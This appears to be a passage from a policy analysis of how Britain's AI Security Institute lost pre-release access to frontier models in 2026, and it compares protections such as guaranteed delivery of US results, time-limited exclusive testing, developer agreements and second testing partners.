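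A longer interruption would have been much worse. The institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it increases by a factor of about 2.4 in six months (2^(6/4.7)), and recent models have improved faster. An institute that lost access for half a year would be advising ministers based on models far weaker than the newest ones.

The Next Web suggested in September that the next launches would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. The first evidence was discouraging, because Kelly counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld within a month. The evidence since the reversal is mixed. Kovacs reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, beat UK AISI's hardest cyber test. This indicates that the model has been through a British test, but not that the test took place before release. It is unclear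 whether UK AISI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 before launch. Publishing a list of the models it has tested, with dates of access, would settle this without revealing any findings.

### Which protection fits which problem

The episode is more than a warning against relying on the United States, because Britain was running its own tests in September 2026 and that did not protect it. Washington could have withheld either the models a national institute needs for testing or the results a government needs if it relies on a partner's evaluation. With a firm agreement to receive CAISI's findings, Britain would still have had those to use when the models stopped coming.

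The table compares four protections against the interruptions of 2026.

| Interruption | Protection most likely to help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The June ban on foreign users | Guaranteed delivery of American results | US law might also stop officials from sharing them |
| Anthropic withholding Mythos 5.1 | A direct agreement with the developer | It is weaker if the US government was behind the decision |
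| The September request to wait | A time limit on exclusive American testing | Washington would have to agree to it |
| Britain's own pause in cyber testing | A second partner with access to the models | An accident can lead a developer to pause outside testing more widely |

#### Guaranteed delivery of results

The existing agreement between Britain and the United States only states an intention to share information. A stronger version would specify what CAISI must send and when. If a developer withholds a model from UK AISI at the US government's request, CAISI would have to send its main findings before the developer releases the model to anyone outside that government. The deadline should depend on the release date, because one that depends on CAISI finishing its work could fall after the launch.

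The first message could be a short list of the tests CAISI had run, the version of the model and any dangerous ability CAISI had found. The full test record could follow later. If the model finds flaws in common software, a warning about those flaws would help British defenders more than a score. American developers must now report security incidents involving their models, according to a White House task force quoted by The Straits Times, and Britain could ask to see those reports.

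If British staff can't get access to a model, Britain could also send a small set of test tasks to CAISI, whose staff would run them on the model and return the transcripts. Britain would get answers to its own questions, but CAISI would then know the tasks, so UK AISI could no longer use them as an independent check on CAISI's work.

No court would enforce such a promise, but Britain does have something to offer in return. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, observed after the Mythos 5.1 report that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If each side's deliveries depended on the other's, an American official who wanted to hold back a result would have to consider what the United States would lose. The two institutes should also practise sharing results. If CAISI regularly sent results on models already on sale, both sides would discover missing permissions and incompatible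 systems before a result became urgent.

#### A time limit on exclusive testing

Britain could accept American agencies going first if their exclusive period is short. Suppose a developer offers 30 days of government testing before wider release. If the Americans have exclusive access for all 30 days, UK AISI can't start until release day. A 14-day limit would give it 16 days, enough for its automated tests and reporting but only a couple of days of manual testing. A 10-day limit would give it 20 days, including nearly a week for specialists to follow up anything worrying. The Americans could keep testing after their exclusive period ended, since both institutes can test at once.

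What happens by default when the period ends matters more than the period's exact length. If UK AISI has to ask again on day 15, an official can delay access by not replying. Access should begin automatically unless the United States gives a reason for an extension, and an extension should trigger the delivery of results.

Two weeks is too short to secure American systems, and the US government may object on that ground. But 30 days would also be too short, and the executive order still lets developers release a model after 30 days. British and American organisations use much of the same software, so if UK AISI's specialists found a flaw in it, their work could also help American defenders.

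#### Direct agreements with developers

UK AISI already works with the main developers voluntarily. It could ask them to commit in writing to telling it when they intend to withhold a model, why, and on what date they will reconsider. They could also agree to pass on any findings CAISI gives them. If the UK had received such notice before the launch of Mythos 5.1, ministers could have raised the matter with Washington in August rather than after the press had reported it.

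But a contract with a company can't override its government, so Anthropic could not have promised to keep serving British testers during the June ban. A written agreement is most useful where the developer has a choice, as it may have had when the White House only asked. Agreements with several developers would still spread the risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic treated Britain differently in the same week.

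Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory, arguing that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". A British law would make it harder for a developer to refuse testing out of convenience, but it would be much less useful against an American export ban. A company subject to both would have to obey the ban and might keep the model off the British market, leaving UK AISI with nothing to test and British businesses without the product.

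Some critics think that no agreement will last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argues that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The return of access a month later weakens his argument only slightly, because access regained through a minister's lobbying can be lost again when another minister gets into a dispute. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, linked British access to Britain's rules on online speech, which have nothing to do with testing. An agreement should at least list the grounds for suspending access, so that officials have to cite one of them.

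#### A second partner

Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain renewed its AI security partnership with Canada. Canadian testers could provide staff, share methods and help test models already on sale. But American law treats them as foreigners too, and a request like September's could easily be extended to them. The EU was no better placed. When its cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, it still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

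The most useful second partner for early access may be an American organisation outside government. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before launch, when UK AISI could not. Britain could pay such an organisation to run agreed tests and share the results, with the developer's consent. This arrangement would not suit classified questions. METR's published contribution to Anthropic's assessment concerned automated AI research. For cyber work, Britain would need a tester with the right skills and secure facilities.

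The EU can help in a different way because it has a legal right to test models. Anthropic provides its general-purpose models in Europe through an Irish company, so the AI Office could probably demand access to Fable 5.1 if it had grounds under the AI Act. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, testing Fable 5.1 with its safeguards removed would reveal much of what Britain had wanted to know. But the test would come after release, and the EU's confidentiality rules might prevent it from sharing the results with Britain. Britain and the Commission would do well to settle in advance whether such results can be shared.
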